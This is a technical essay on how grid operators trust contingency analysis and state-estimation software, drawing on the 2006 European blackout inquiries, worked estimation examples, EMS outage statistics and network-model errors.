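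The main account of what followed is UCTE's *Final Report System Disturbance on 4 November 2006*. UCTE was the association of transmission operators in continental Europe, so the companies were in effect investigating one another, and the investigators relied on information from the companies without auditing it directly. Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, also examined the events of that evening in its *Bericht über die Systemstörung im deutschen und europäischen Verbundsystem* (2007). It sent questions to all four German transmission operators and visited two of their control centres.

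The yard first asked for an outage at 01:00 on 5 November. E.ON Netz studied the effect and told its neighbours, RWE in western Germany and TenneT in the Netherlands. Both ran their own N-1 analyses, found that their grids would be heavily loaded but secure, and arranged to reduce cross-border trade for those hours. On 3 November the yard asked to bring the outage forward by three hours, to 22:00 on the 4th. E.ON Netz agreed, but didn't tell the neighbours until about 19:00 on the 4th. By then it was too late to cut the trade in the same way.

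The two reports differ slightly on how E.ON Netz checked the new time. UCTE's chronology mentions a new analysis that showed no N-1 violation, but its chapter on causes says E.ON Netz made only an "empirical" evaluation, meaning one based on experience, and did not think a contingency analysis necessary. The Bundesnetzagentur found that E.ON Netz had run neither an N-1 calculation nor a simulation. According to the regulator, E.ON Netz reasoned that demand would be higher and wind output lower at the earlier hour, which should reduce the east-to-west power flow. This was a sensible way to judge whether the flow would rise or fall, but it could not establish how much spare capacity would remain.

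At 21:29 on the evening of the blackout, E.ON Netz's staff removed the Conneforde–Diele line from a model using current data and calculated the resulting flows, which were all within limits. This showed that the grid would be fine with the line off, but not whether it would still be fine if another line then failed, as the N-1 criterion requires. UCTE found that the staff assumed "without numerical computation" that the grid would meet this criterion, although E.ON Netz's own rules required them to check it.

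They switched off the line's two circuits at 21:38 and 21:39. Warnings appeared immediately for two other lines, Elsen–Twistetal and Elsen–Bechterdissen. The operators knew that an internal rule allowed equipment to run up to 25 per cent over its limit for a while, and saw no need to act immediately. UCTE later simulated the grid's state at this point and found that if either of those two lines had failed, a third, Landesbergen–Wehrendorf, would have overloaded and tripped at once. One more calculation would have shown the operators that the grid had been insecure since the ship's line was switched off.

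According to the Bundesnetzagentur, the main reason nobody ran the N-1 analysis was E.ON Netz's equipment. The other German operators had software that ran a full analysis automatically, usually every 15 minutes. E.ON Netz's control room could only run one by hand. Its staff had to choose an element to remove, decide which other equipment to check, look at the resulting flows, and then start again with the next element. They also decided whether to run the analysis at all.

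E.ON Netz had attributed the event largely to human error and a misjudgement of the situation, but the Bundesnetzagentur rejected this as too one-sided. An automatic analysis gives staff a result to interpret, whereas staff at E.ON Netz first had to decide whether they needed one, when they already felt fairly sure of the answer. The regulator also accepted that an automatic N-1 analysis is worthless if staff ignore or misread it.

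The staff don't seem to have distrusted their software. They ran a load-flow calculation at 21:29 and believed the result before switching off a major line. They seem to have skipped the N-1 calculation because they thought they knew what it would show. Their attitude was closer to that of the small transmission group in the western American interviews, which saw little use for the tools because its operators knew their grid well. But E.ON Netz's grid was neither small nor simple, and that evening construction work at another substation, Borken, had closed off one of the usual east–west routes.

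The events that followed offer the best direct comparison of experience with calculation in any of the three cases. The Landesbergen–Wehrendorf line joined E.ON Netz's grid to RWE's, and the companies had set its protection to trip at different currents, 3,000 amperes at E.ON Netz's end and 2,100 at RWE's. E.ON Netz rang RWE at 21:41 to ask whether everything was still in order, and RWE mentioned its safety limit of about 1,800 amperes. The line was already carrying about 1,780. Just after 22:05 the current rose to roughly 1,900, and RWE rang E.ON Netz to ask for urgent action.

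E.ON Netz's staff decided to connect two busbars (the heavy conductors to which a substation's lines attach) at Landesbergen, expecting this to lower the line's current by about 80 amperes. Because they were in a hurry, they did no calculation and did not consult RWE. According to UCTE's simulations, connecting the busbars raised the current by 67 amperes. The line tripped two seconds later. Within another 15 seconds or so, the European grid had split into three, and more than 15 million households lost power.

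PNNL's researchers say operators can nearly always tell whether an action will raise or lower a flow, and only have trouble estimating by how much. Here, on an unusual evening, experienced staff got the direction wrong. UCTE did not count their decision as a cause of the disturbance, because the grid was insecure before they switched the busbars.

Even a calculation might not have been enough. E.ON Netz's dispatchers said they had not known the protection setting at RWE's end. RWE replied that it had sent the figures in 2003 and mentioned them by phone that evening. The Bundesnetzagentur could not explain why the dispatchers failed to use information E.ON Netz already had. Someone who believed the line would trip at 3,000 amperes, and who was used to tolerating a 25 per cent overload, could have seen a predicted current of 2,200 or 2,300 amperes and carried on. As with IID's turbines, the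 mistake would have been in the policy for handling a correct number.

### Would an inquiry have noticed distrust?

No official account of these blackouts describes an operator who read a contingency result and rejected it as false. This absence is notable because the investigators examined so many control rooms, but it is weaker evidence than it seems.

The investigators were looking for the causes of a cascade and for broken rules, so attitudes to software were at most a side issue. They would describe an operator who had given up on RTCA months earlier as someone who "was not actively monitoring" the results, the phrase the 2011 inquiry used for IID's operator. The investigators published nothing on whether that operator had once opened the display more often. Admitting that a control room disregarded its own security software could also have hurt the companies legally and with regulators.

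These cases are also subject to a selection effect, because inquiries follow disasters. If most of the predictions that operators distrust are false, operators are usually right to ignore them, and nobody investigates because nothing happens. Distrust may do most of its damage in small ways, such as unnecessary phone calls or a few hours of running the grid closer to its limits than anyone intended. A sample of three blackouts would miss both the justified distrust and the small harms.

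Distrust among managers could also matter. Those who don't expect much from contingency analysis will be slow to buy it, connect it to live data or display it where people can see it, and their operators will then lack results for reasons that look purely technical. This would explain MISO's immature tools, E.ON Netz's manual ones and the idle programs at Arizona Public Service, but cost and inertia would explain them just as well. There is also some evidence against the idea, because two of these companies were investing in the tools, which they presumably would not have done if they thought the results worthless. Arizona Public Service was already working with a vendor to get RTCA running before the blackout, and by February 2007 E.ON Netz was preparing a new control room with automatic N-1 analysis.

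When the inquiries document misplaced trust, the problem is nearly always too much trust. FirstEnergy's operators trusted alarms that had gone silent, IID trusted a plan that needed ten minutes when it had four, and E.ON Netz's staff trusted their own judgment of the grid's condition. More confidence in RTCA would not have helped MISO or WALC, though it might have helped E.ON Netz if it had led someone to work through the cases by hand.

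This need not contradict what western operators told Whitely and colleagues about ignoring RTCA, because those operators were describing ordinary shifts. Distrust could be common on such shifts and still rarely cause a blackout, since operators can disbelieve the software's results only if the software is working and someone looks at them.

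## When the state estimator fails or misleads

The state estimator can stop working, as it did at MISO in 2003, and real-time contingency analysis (RTCA) then stops too. It can also keep running but give RTCA a wrong estimate of the grid's state that looks just like a correct one. Operators have reason to react differently to these two failures. The mathematics of state estimation explains why both happen.

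### Why engineers gave up the on-line power flow

A power flow is a calculation of voltages and line flows from known generation and demand. In the mid-1960s, as soon as computers could solve one, operations engineers wanted to run it on live measurements and use the result as the base case for contingency studies. When they fed in all the measured loads and generation, the calculation would not converge. The power engineer Anjan Bose recounts this history in the foreword to Vinnakota and Nuthalapati's *Experiences on Use of State Estimator in Power System Operations* (2024), a collection of accounts from control centres around the world.

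A power flow treats its inputs as exact. Suppose the meters show generators producing 10,000 megawatts and customers drawing 9,900, while the lines lose 250 as heat. No set of voltages fits all of those figures, so the power flow has no solution. Bose credits Fred Schweppe of MIT with realising that noise in the measurements caused the problem, and that engineers should look for the voltages that fit the readings best. According to Bose, this method always produced an answer, and adding measurements of voltages and line flows made the answer more accurate.

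In the early 1980s, Vinnakota and Nuthalapati recall, operators hesitated to run the state estimator because it slowed down the SCADA displays on the same computer. This was a sensible objection, and it did not reflect doubt about the estimator's results. Control centres now depend on the estimator so heavily that one failed run can require a round-the-clock support team to respond. If the estimator stays down, the real-time market that dispatches power plants may stop until a backup takes over.

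### How the estimator finds an answer and checks it

The estimator looks for the voltages x that minimise the weighted sum of squared mismatches, J(x). The program begins with a guess, which may be the previous solution or a "flat start" with every voltage at its nominal value and every phase angle at zero. It works out what each meter would read if the guess were right, and how much each reading would change if each voltage changed slightly. These sensitivities form a matrix H. The correction to the guess is then

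Δx = (HᵀR⁻¹H)⁻¹ HᵀR⁻¹ (z − h(x))

where z and h(x) are the actual and expected readings, and R is a diagonal matrix of the squared meter errors, σᵢ². The program adds the correction, recalculates H and repeats. There is a best fit for any set of readings, which is presumably what Bose means by always getting an answer, but the iteration doesn't always reach it.

The matrix in brackets can be inverted only if the measurements determine every voltage. Engineers call the grid observable when this condition holds. A grid with N buses (electrical connection points) has 2N − 1 unknowns, because each bus has a voltage magnitude and a phase angle, and one angle serves as the reference. The estimator needs at least that many measurements, and they must be in the right places, because a second meter on one line adds little information about a substation with no meters. Engineers fill such gaps with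 pseudo-measurements, such as a substation's usual share of regional demand, and give them a large σ so that they have little effect on the estimate.

An estimator can detect errors only if it has more measurements than unknowns. If it had exactly as many, it would fit the readings perfectly however wrong they were. Engineers can use the spare measurements to run a chi-square test. If the only errors are random ones of the expected size, J at the best fit follows a chi-square distribution with m − n degrees of freedom, where m is the number of measurements and n the number of unknowns. With two spare measurements, J would exceed 5.99 by chance only 5 per cent of the time, so a larger value suggests bad data. But good data would still fail that test in about 14 of the 288 five-minute runs in a day, which is a reason to use a higher threshold.

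The chi-square test doesn't identify the bad reading. For that, engineers compare each meter's residual, rᵢ (its reading minus the estimated value), with the spread they would expect from random error alone:

normalized residual = |rᵢ| / (σᵢ √(1 − kᵢ))

Here kᵢ, between 0 and 1, is how closely the estimate follows meter i. If few other meters provide information about the same quantity, kᵢ is close to 1 and even a small residual is suspicious. If no others do, kᵢ is exactly 1, the residual is always zero, and no test of this kind can find an error in that meter. The usual routine finds the reading with the largest normalized residual, deletes it if that residual exceeds about 3, solves again, and repeats until no normalized residual exceeds the threshold.

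The state estimator's bad-data routine works well for a single bad meter among many good ones. But it assumes that the model of the grid's connections is correct, so when that model is wrong, it treats the resulting errors as meter errors.

### Unsolved, poorly solved and wrong

When the state estimator does not converge, RTCA produces no new results either. Possible causes include a wrongly modelled line, unusual stress on the grid and poorly chosen weights.

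A state estimator can also converge on a solution with high mismatch, meaning that the best fit disagrees with the measurements by more than the acceptable margin. This happened in MISO's run at 12:15 on the day of the 2003 blackout. Such a solution may still be usable. If all the mismatch is around one substation, the estimate could be good far from it, and an operator who knows where the mismatch is can keep using the rest. The utility Entergy, in its chapter of Vinnakota and Nuthalapati's collection, diagnoses runs that did not converge separately from those that gave mismatched solutions. CAISO scores the quality of each solution and releases results to other programs only if the score is good enough.

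An estimate can also converge, pass the bad-data tests and be wrong. A grid with three buses is enough to show how.

### An open line modelled as closed

Three lines, each with a reactance of 0.1, connect buses 1, 2 and 3 in a triangle. A power station at bus 1 injects 1.0 unit of power (say 100 megawatts), and a town at bus 2 consumes it. Bus 3 has neither generation nor demand. Line 1–2 is open, so all the power flows through bus 3, but the control room's model shows the line as closed.

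In a simplified calculation that ignores losses and reactive power, the flow on a line is the difference in phase angle between its ends, divided by its reactance. Let a be the flow from 1 to 3 and b the flow from 3 to 2. The angle differences across lines 1–3 and 3–2 add up to the difference across line 1–2, and all the reactances are equal, so in the model, line 1–2 must carry a + b. The injection at bus 1 must then be 2a + b, and the consumption at bus 2 must be a + 2b.

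Meters measure the flows on the two closed lines and the injections at buses 1 and 2, and all four read correctly. The estimator has to reconcile a = 1, b = 1, 2a + b = 1 and a + 2b = 1, which is impossible. With equal weights, it minimises

(1 − a)² + (1 − b)² + (1 − 2a − b)² + (1 − a − 2b)²

The answer is a = b = 0.4, which puts 0.8 on the open line. The meter error is 0.02.

| Meter | Reading | Estimate | Residual | Normalized residual |
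|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flow 1–3 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 35.9 |
| Flow 3–2 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 35.9 |
| Injection at bus 1 | 1.0 | 1.2 | −0.2 | 18.3 |
| Injection at bus 2 | −1.0 | −1.2 | 0.2 | 18.3 |

The squared residuals add up to 0.8, and dividing by 0.02² gives a test value of 2,000. With four measurements and two unknown angles, the threshold is 5.99, so the chi-square test correctly shows that something is badly wrong. But the largest normalized residuals belong to the two flow meters, which are accurate.

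Suppose the program deletes the reading for line 1–3 and solves again. The test value falls to about 714, still far above 3.84, the threshold for one spare measurement. The three remaining normalized residuals are all about 26.7, so the test gives no reason to delete one reading rather than another. If the program deletes the other flow meter, which was tied for worst in the first run, the fit becomes perfect. The program then estimates a flow of 0.33 units on each closed line and 0.67 units on the open line.

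Two readings remain for two unknowns, so the fit is perfect whatever the meters read. A well-designed program would warn that this part of the grid has no spare measurements left. On a real grid with thousands of measurements, though, losing two would hardly change the totals.

RTCA then uses this estimate. If every line can carry 1.2, RTCA calculates that line 1–2 could carry the whole load after the loss of either other line, so it lists no violation. In reality, losing either closed line would black out the town. If line 1–2 were rated at only 0.6, the estimator would instead show it at 111 per cent of its limit. The operator, who may have opened that line for maintenance a few hours earlier, would see an overload on a line that was carrying no power.

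Even if a meter on the open line correctly read zero, the ordinary routine would still start by deleting a good reading. The test value would rise to about 3,333, but the two correct flow meters would still have the largest normalized residuals, nearly 40.

Berthier and Bobba describe a related weakness of the residual test in the context of cyber-attack. An attacker who can change several readings together can choose false values that satisfy the circuit equations. These values agree with one another and with the model, so the residuals look normal. In the three-bus case nobody has tampered with the readings, but the program discards the true ones that contradict its model of the network, and those that remain agree with it.

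### What each kind of failure does to trust

When the state estimator fails to converge and the screen makes this clear, operators know they have no current result and must use other methods for a while. The failure gives them no reason to doubt the results they get when the software works. If it fails often, they will stop counting on it being available, but they can still sensibly believe the next good solution completely.

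A wrong solution that passes its tests is more damaging than an outright failure because the operator discovers it only when something else contradicts it, such as a meter reading, a phone call or a field crew's report. The operator then knows that a clean result can be wrong and, unless someone traces the error to one switch, cannot limit that doubt to one part of the grid.

In the three-bus example, the SCADA display would show 1.0 on line 1–3 while the estimator showed 0.33, and an operator who believed the meter would be right. The western operators who went back to direct measurements were in a similar position. Most of their complaints to Whitely and colleagues were about wrong models rather than outages. That fits the idea that hidden errors damage trust more than outages do, although the interviews were not designed to compare the two.

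A stopped program is a visible failure only if the display shows plainly when it last solved. MISO's estimator was idle for an hour and a half before anyone noticed, and old contingency results can mislead an operator as much as wrong ones.

### How often the software is lost

Long outages are now rare. NERC's *2025 State of Reliability* (2025) counts 42 events in 2024 in which a North American control room lost some or all of its energy management system (EMS), the suite that includes SCADA, the estimator and RTCA. That was up from 33 in 2023, though the five-year trend was still downward. Twenty-seven were complete losses of monitoring or control. Losses of the state estimator or RTCA rose from six to ten. None of the events led to the loss of generation, transmission lines or customer load.

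The average outage between 2020 and 2024 lasted 77 minutes, and NERC calculates that the systems were available 99.992 per cent of the time. That is about 42 minutes of outage a year, or one average outage roughly every 22 months. Since losses of the estimator or RTCA made up about a quarter of the 2024 events, a typical control room would lose either tool only once every seven or eight years.

Software was the largest cause over the five years, followed by communications and maintenance. NERC's software category includes modelling problems and corrupted databases as well as ordinary bugs. The main cause of the estimator and RTCA losses in 2024 was external modelling, which covers other companies' grids. Many companies had extended their external models to see more of what happened around them, and this brought in more bad data and wrong connections.

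The complete losses could have simpler causes. Some companies ran the EMS at one control centre remotely from another, and lost it when a network licence expired or a firewall problem broke the connection. Another company lost all monitoring and control because someone set the network time up incorrectly when replacing a failed GPS clock.

In 2025, the state estimator at ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, converged in more than 99.98 per cent of runs, against a goal of 97 per cent, according to the *2025 Assessment of Reliability Performance* by Texas RE, which oversees reliability in the region. At one run every five minutes, that would be at most about 21 failures in the year, whereas the goal would allow more than 3,000. Transmission operators in the region had five reviewable losses of SCADA or EMS, which lasted about 79 minutes on average. Texas RE (2026) later noted that none of these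 losses came from problems at outside communications providers.

The American Public Power Association (2026) reports that NERC's 2026 edition found the continent's grid still reliable in 2025 but harder to operate. Solar, wind and battery plants kept growing in number, and data centres twice cut their demand by more than 1,000 megawatts. Modellers must add each new plant and substation correctly, often to several companies' models, so the modelling failures NERC saw in 2024 could well become more common.

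These figures are a poor measure of how often operators see the software fail. NERC's five-year total of 231 reportable EMS events includes only those that lasted more than 30 minutes. Vinnakota and Nuthalapati write that support teams often try to keep the estimator's downtime below 20 minutes to avoid trouble with NERC's rules. Operators could see an estimator fail for ten minutes every week without any of those failures appearing in the total.

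The figures also don't show how often the estimator's solutions were wrong. In Texas, telemetry for the points most critical to the estimator was only 92.4 per cent available in 2025, yet the estimator almost always converged. This is partly a success, because the method is supposed to cope with missing data. But it also means that a convergence rate is poor evidence of accuracy, as in the three-bus example, where the estimator converged every time.

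Average availability also doesn't show when failures happen. If outages happened at random, an availability of 99.992 per cent would mean a one in 12,500 chance that a system was down at any given moment. But in *Linear State Estimator Deployment for Real-Time Power System Monitoring*, Silva-Saravia, Nath and colleagues (2022) report that conventional estimators are more likely to fail to converge when the grid is under stress or has lost several elements. Most of these researchers worked for the vendor of an alternative or for the utility that bought it, so they had an interest in making this claim, and they give no failure rates. The claim is still plausible, because when lines are tripping, the model is more likely to be out of date and the previous solution is a worse first guess.

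Contingency analysis can have similar trouble even when the estimator works. During an ice storm in January 2025, ERCOT lost about thirty lines on its lower-voltage transmission network, on top of planned outages, and RTCA could not solve some contingencies. It is hard to tell whether an unsolved contingency reflects a numerical problem or a grid that would have no workable state after that loss. ERCOT took the safer course of declaring a transmission emergency until it could work out which lines to switch, rather than dismissing the unsolved cases as software trouble.

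### Checking the map and dropping the iteration

The direct remedy for a topology error is to test the assumed switch positions as well as the meter readings. In the three-bus example, a program could repeat the estimate with line 1–2 open. All four readings would then fit exactly, and that is two more than the estimate needs. With the line closed, the model fits perfectly only after the program deletes two readings, which leaves none to check the answer against. One wrong switch position is a much better explanation than two meters that failed at the same time and happened to agree.

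A program can't try every combination of switches on a large grid, so it has to concentrate on the area around the large residuals. It can also catch the simplest cases before estimating anything. For example, if a line is closed in the model but its meters read zero, someone should check the breaker. ERCOT's chapter in Vinnakota and Nuthalapati's collection includes consistency checks on measurements and topology, and Entergy's has a section on detecting bad topology. Neither kind of check can do much where there is no telemetry, which is where the western operators found many of their wrong connections.

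Engineers have more routine measures for runs that do not converge. Software at the Canadian utility BC Hydro detects when the estimator has stalled and reruns it automatically after a convergence failure. The software can also force a flat start, which helps if the previous solution has become a poor initial guess.

A more ambitious approach is to avoid iteration altogether. Phasor measurement units (PMUs) record the size and phase angle of voltages and currents, using satellite time so that readings from distant substations refer to the same instant. If engineers write each voltage and current as a complex number, the relation between the measurements and the unknown voltages is linear:

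z = Hx + error

H now depends only on the network model and not on a guess, so the estimator can calculate the best fit in one step:

x = (HᵀR⁻¹H)⁻¹ HᵀR⁻¹z

As long as the measurements make the grid observable, this linear state estimator can't fail to converge, because it has nothing to iterate.

In 2020, American Electric Power (AEP), a large US utility, began a project to install a state estimator that used 533 PMUs in three regions. It solved 30 times a second, compared with about once a minute for a conventional estimator. Silva-Saravia and colleagues report that by 2022 it was running in AEP's training, testing and staging systems, and that the company wanted it as a backup for when the EMS failed.

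A linear estimator can cover only the parts of the grid that PMUs reach, directly or from the other end of a line. On AEP's 765-kilovolt network in the PJM region, 14 of 30 substations had PMUs, and the estimator extended coverage to 26. At 345 kilovolts in the same region, it covered 49 of 90 substations. In the Texas part of AEP's territory, it raised coverage at 345 kilovolts from 38 to 56 per cent. This partial coverage would be valuable in an emergency, but it cannot yet fully replace an estimate of the whole grid.

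Silva-Saravia and colleagues describe the estimator as independent of the EMS, but it takes its network model and the positions of breakers and switches from the EMS. An error in those positions would affect both estimators, and if the EMS went down, the backup might be working from old positions. The backup does check its incoming phasor data with six validation routines. But the three-bus calculation was also linear and needed no iteration, and it still put power on an open line. A linear estimator avoids failures to converge, which operators can see most easily, but it can still produce a wrong answer, which gives them better reason for distrust.

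Control-room operators also have to adopt the new tool. In 2022 AEP was still planning to train its operators on it and use their feedback to write procedures. AEP's chapter in the 2024 collection still lists a proposed training plan among the next steps towards adoption.

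## Network models and the view beyond one's own system

AEP's linear estimator and real-time contingency analysis (RTCA) both use the network model from the energy management system (EMS), a database of lines, transformers, switches and limits. A model's fidelity is how closely results calculated from it match the real grid's behavior, and it can be good for one purpose but poor for another. Meter readings keep the estimate of present flows close to the real values even when parts of the model are wrong. RTCA predicts the effects of failures that haven't happened yet, which can't be metered, so its results depend much more on the model.

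### How a model goes out of date

| Part of the model | How it becomes wrong | Who learns of the change first |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters, such as a transformer's impedance | A crew replaces the equipment, or someone enters the figure incorrectly | The equipment's owner |
| Ratings | The owner re-rates a line or changes the setting at which protection trips it | The owner's engineers |
| Connections | A new substation opens, or a crew moves a switch that has no telemetry | Field crews and the operators directing them |
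| Contingency definitions | Engineers change which equipment trips together | Protection engineers |
| Neighbouring systems | A neighbour builds something or takes it out for maintenance | The neighbour, then the reliability coordinator (RC) |

An EMS engineer, rather than the people in the last column, usually maintains the model and can only correct what others report. Texas RE's *Data for Power System Modeling* describes the formal process for planning models, in which planners specify the data they need and a schedule for owners to submit it at least every 13 months. Control rooms need updates sooner, so RCs and transmission operators (TOPs) write their own data specifications and rely on telemetry and outage notices for day-to-day changes.

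Contingency definitions are easy to get wrong because one fault can disconnect several pieces of equipment. American regulators have held since 2007 that a simulated failure should disconnect everything the real one would. In the 2011 blackout, an automatic scheme on a line towards San Diego tripped generators to protect a transformer at El Centro, although the transformer was at only 38 per cent of its normal rating. An engineer who had modelled the scheme from its purpose would have expected it to do nothing, so RTCA needed the scheme's actual settings.

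### Two impedances for the same transformers

In 2011, the Coachella Valley transformers had an impedance of 0.1 per unit (a fraction of a standard reference impedance) in the planning model but 0.05 in the reliability coordinator's real-time contingency analysis model. Investigators found that this difference changed the transformers' computed loading by about 16 per cent.

A factor of two made so little difference because the transformers are only one part of a loop. If power can take two routes, the share that goes through the transformers is inversely proportional to the impedance all the way round. Call the impedance of everything else in the loop K. Then

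(K + 0.10) / (K + 0.05) = 1.16

which gives a K of about 0.26. Halving the transformers' impedance reduces the total from about 0.36 to 0.31. The real network has many loops, so this is only a sketch, but it also suggests that the RTCA model overstated the loading.

The 16 per cent error mattered because protection disconnected the transformers at a loading of 127 per cent. If the planning model gave a loading of 110 per cent, which was their emergency rating, the RTCA model would give about 128. An operator would therefore have some time to respond after a failure if the planning model was right, but almost none if the RTCA model was right.

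It is fairly obvious that a wrong model loses credibility when someone finds the error. It is less obvious why the other model should lose any. Suppose an operator thinks each model has a 95 per cent chance of being right about a transformer, and that their errors are independent. Then the operator learns that they disagree. They can't both be right, so the chance that either particular one is right becomes

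0.95 × 0.05 / (1 − 0.95²) ≈ 0.49

The operator's confidence in each model has fallen from near certainty to slightly below 50%. An engineer could settle the matter by finding the manufacturer's test report, but an operator on a night shift probably couldn't. Under CAISO's rule, the operator works to the more restrictive result without knowing which result is correct. If the restrictive model is the faulty one, the operator may pay repeatedly to clear false violations.

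The doubt can also extend to other equipment. The 2011 investigators did not compare all the other parameters, but they thought a discrepancy on such important transformers put the rest in question. How much an operator should share that suspicion depends on the cause. A faulty procedure for converting data would be a good reason to doubt the model's figures for a line two hundred miles away, but one mistyped figure would be little reason to.

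Automatic checks may not catch this sort of error. NERC's *Case Quality Metric Assessment* (2023) evaluates planning models partly by whether the data for each piece of equipment are reasonable. Both 0.05 and 0.1 are plausible impedances for a large transformer, so either would probably pass.

### Half a contingency list

Disagreement between two models can also be useful. NERC's short June 2018 account, *Back Office EMS Support Tools Impact Real-Time Situational Awareness*, describes a call from a reliability coordinator (RC) to a transmission operator (TOP) about a particular contingency. The TOP's operator investigated and found that the control room's own results were incomplete. Half of the contingency lists were switched off, but the analysis appeared up to date because the state estimator's solution had a valid time stamp.

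A support engineer accidentally changed the live contingency analysis while running a back-office study. The engineer had opened the table of contingencies in a new window, which belonged to the live system rather than the study. The EMS allowed one user at a time to lock the live case. If anyone had held the lock, the engineer would have received a warning. Nobody did, so the changes went into the live analysis, and no alarm alerted the operators. The company later instructed its support staff not to release the lock when they finished work.

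On an RTCA display, a contingency that the program hasn't run looks the same as one that would cause no trouble. The time stamp was correct, but it applied only to the state estimate. Showing the number of contingencies run next to the number expected would be a better check. RC West runs about 8,400 contingencies, so its operators would then easily notice if half were missing.

NERC, which had heard of similar events elsewhere, recommended separate test systems, coloured borders to distinguish study windows from live ones, and read-only access to live data for people running studies. These are sensible precautions, but in this case the fault was discovered because the RC was running its own list. If the RC had been using a copy of the company's list, it would have had the same gap and no reason to call.

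That makes the RC's model a valuable check on a company's own model, provided it is complete. Calhoun and Thiry suggest that companies ask how they know the RC has their entire model and runs all of their contingencies. This is especially important for a company that plans to use the RC's results when its own tools fail.

### Where the model stops

No company models the whole continent in full detail. Beyond some point, engineers replace the outside grid with a simpler model called an external equivalent. The crudest kind is a pseudo-generator, a fictitious plant at the far end of a tie line (a line that crosses into a neighbour's system). It produces or absorbs whatever power the line's meter shows. The Imperial Irrigation District (IID) modelled its neighbours this way in 2011, and some other operators could see only one or two buses beyond their borders.

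A small example shows what this hides. Suppose 1,300 megawatts flow from east to west along three routes. Two of them, lines A and B, belong to neighbouring utilities. The third crosses a small utility and consists of a tie line at each end with a pair of identical transformers between them. The calculation leaves out losses and reactive power, as the earlier three-bus one did, so the power divides in inverse proportion to reactance.

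| | Line A | Line B | Utility's route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactance | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Flow now (MW) | 800 | 400 | 100 |
| Flow after line A trips (MW) | 0 | 1,040 | 260 |

Each transformer is rated at 90 megawatts and now carries 50. If line A tripped, each would carry 130, or 144 per cent of its rating.

The utility's model contains the two transformers and the tie lines, with a pseudo-generator producing 100 megawatts at the eastern end and another absorbing 100 at the western end. The state estimator fits this model to all the meter readings perfectly. But RTCA can't simulate the loss of line A, because the model doesn't include that line, so it will never list the resulting overload.

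The same equivalent can also produce a false violation. Suppose the utility loses one transformer, which raises the reactance of its route from 0.8 to 1.0. In reality some power would move to the neighbours' lines, leaving about 81 megawatts on the surviving transformer, or 90 per cent of its rating. The pseudo-generators can't represent that rerouting and keep pushing 100 megawatts through, so RTCA reports 111 per cent. Because the equivalent can cause both kinds of error, an operator at this utility would have reason to doubt RTCA whether or not it gives a warning.

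In 2011, when the 500-kilovolt line in Arizona tripped, about 12 per cent of its flow, or 168 megawatts, moved onto IID's 92-kilovolt network. IID's control room saw the load on its transformers jump but couldn't see why, because it did not learn in real time that the line had tripped. CAISO could see no further into IID's system than one tie line, so it couldn't monitor the transformers.

IID's study for that day did include the outside grid, but it used a model of a heavy summer day, when nearly every power station is running. By September, owners had begun taking plants out for maintenance, and more than 600 megawatts of generation in Mexico that would have relieved IID's transformers was off. CAISO had posted the outage on its public website, but IID didn't know about it. The model also put 1,118 megawatts on the Arizona line, which was carrying 1,391 when it tripped. As a result, the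 study did not show that losing the line would push the Coachella Valley transformers to their trip point.

Forecast models can be wrong in much better-equipped systems. The association of European transmission operators, ENTSO-E (2021), found that the split of the continental grid in January 2021 began with higher flows than the grid models had predicted. These flows overloaded a busbar coupler, a switch joining two parts of a substation, at Ernestinovo in Croatia.

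### How far out to look

A better equivalent would connect the two ends of the utility's route with one fictitious line representing A and B together. With a reactance of about 0.067, this line would give the right result for the loss of a transformer. But RTCA still couldn't simulate the loss of line A alone unless the utility modeled line A itself and received live data on whether it was in service.

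Engineers therefore need a way to choose which outside equipment to include. In the example, losing line A would move 160 of its 800 megawatts onto the utility's network, an influence of 20 per cent, which is clearly enough to matter. European operators must assess how strongly outside elements affect their grid and set thresholds for which to observe and which to count as contingencies, according to a document from NESO, Britain's electricity system operator. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) developed an index for the same purpose and tried its modelling guidelines on three utilities.

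Using data from neighbouring systems can also cause a state estimator to fail. NERC's *External Model Data Causing State Estimator to Not Converge* (2018) describes several companies that received accurate live data from a neighbour whose grid had changed. Their models still had the old layout, so the readings didn't match the model and the estimator couldn't find a solution. NERC's *Loss of State Estimator due to Contradicting Information from Dual ICCP Clusters* (2020) reports a case in which two data links sent opposing positions for the same equipment. Hundreds of external devices appeared to switch back and forth, and the estimator failed.

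NERC advises companies either to model an outside area in enough detail, with enough measurements, or to use very little live data from it. A half-detailed model can be worse than a crude one because the readings have to fit connections that may be wrong. Some companies got their estimators working again by freezing the outside data at the last good solution, and others by giving it less weight or deleting the troublesome readings. These are reasonable repairs for an hour or two, but frozen data won't show that a neighbour has just lost a line. When operators see a new solution, they should be able to tell whether its outside data is also current.

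### Validation and exchange

FERC's *Order Approving Inverter-Based Resources and Generators Modeling Reliability Standards* (2026) distinguishes two ways of checking a model. Verification compares the model's structure and values with the equipment's design and settings. Validation compares simulated behaviour with measurements. For the Coachella Valley transformers, an engineer would verify the impedance by checking it against the test report, and validate it by checking whether the model reproduced the measured flows.

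The standards approved in that order require planning coordinators to compare their models with the grid's actual behaviour at least every 24 months. They also require the models that companies submit for operations to be consistent with those they submit for planning, except where operations need changes. This second requirement is aimed at the kind of discrepancy found in 2011.

Models that are consistent with each other can still be inaccurate, though. If a company copies a wrong impedance from its planning model into its operations model, both models contain the same error, and comparing them won't reveal it. Comparison with measurements is the better safeguard, but even that can be partly circular. NERC's *Reliability Standard MOD-033-1*, an earlier version of the validation rule, allowed planners to use a state estimator's solution as evidence of what the grid had done, and that solution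 also comes from a network model.

Exchanging models is harder than it should be, given that a standard format exists. The Common Information Model lets different vendors' software describe the same equipment, and NERC suggests that RCs use it to pass changes on to everyone who models the area. NERC also recommends common names, since different systems may use different cryptic abbreviations for the same substation. When EPRI proposed that utilities use the format to manage their own models, it called the format mature but not widely used for that purpose. According to EPRI, AEP started a programme to manage model data across planning, protection and operations, and ran into many of the usual difficulties of integrating such systems.

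### Plants and loads that change the answer

Solar farms, wind farms and batteries connect to the grid through inverters, whose settings largely determine how the plants respond to a fault. *Inverter-Based Resource Model Quality Deficiencies*, from MRO, the reliability body for the Midwest, discusses a 2025 NERC report on models that do not match the plants' real behaviour. Some owners rely mainly on manufacturers and consultants for their models, and do not always check them against tests or recorded disturbances. Castellanos's *Verification of Models and Data with an IBR Focus* also reports that these models often fail to reflect actual performance.

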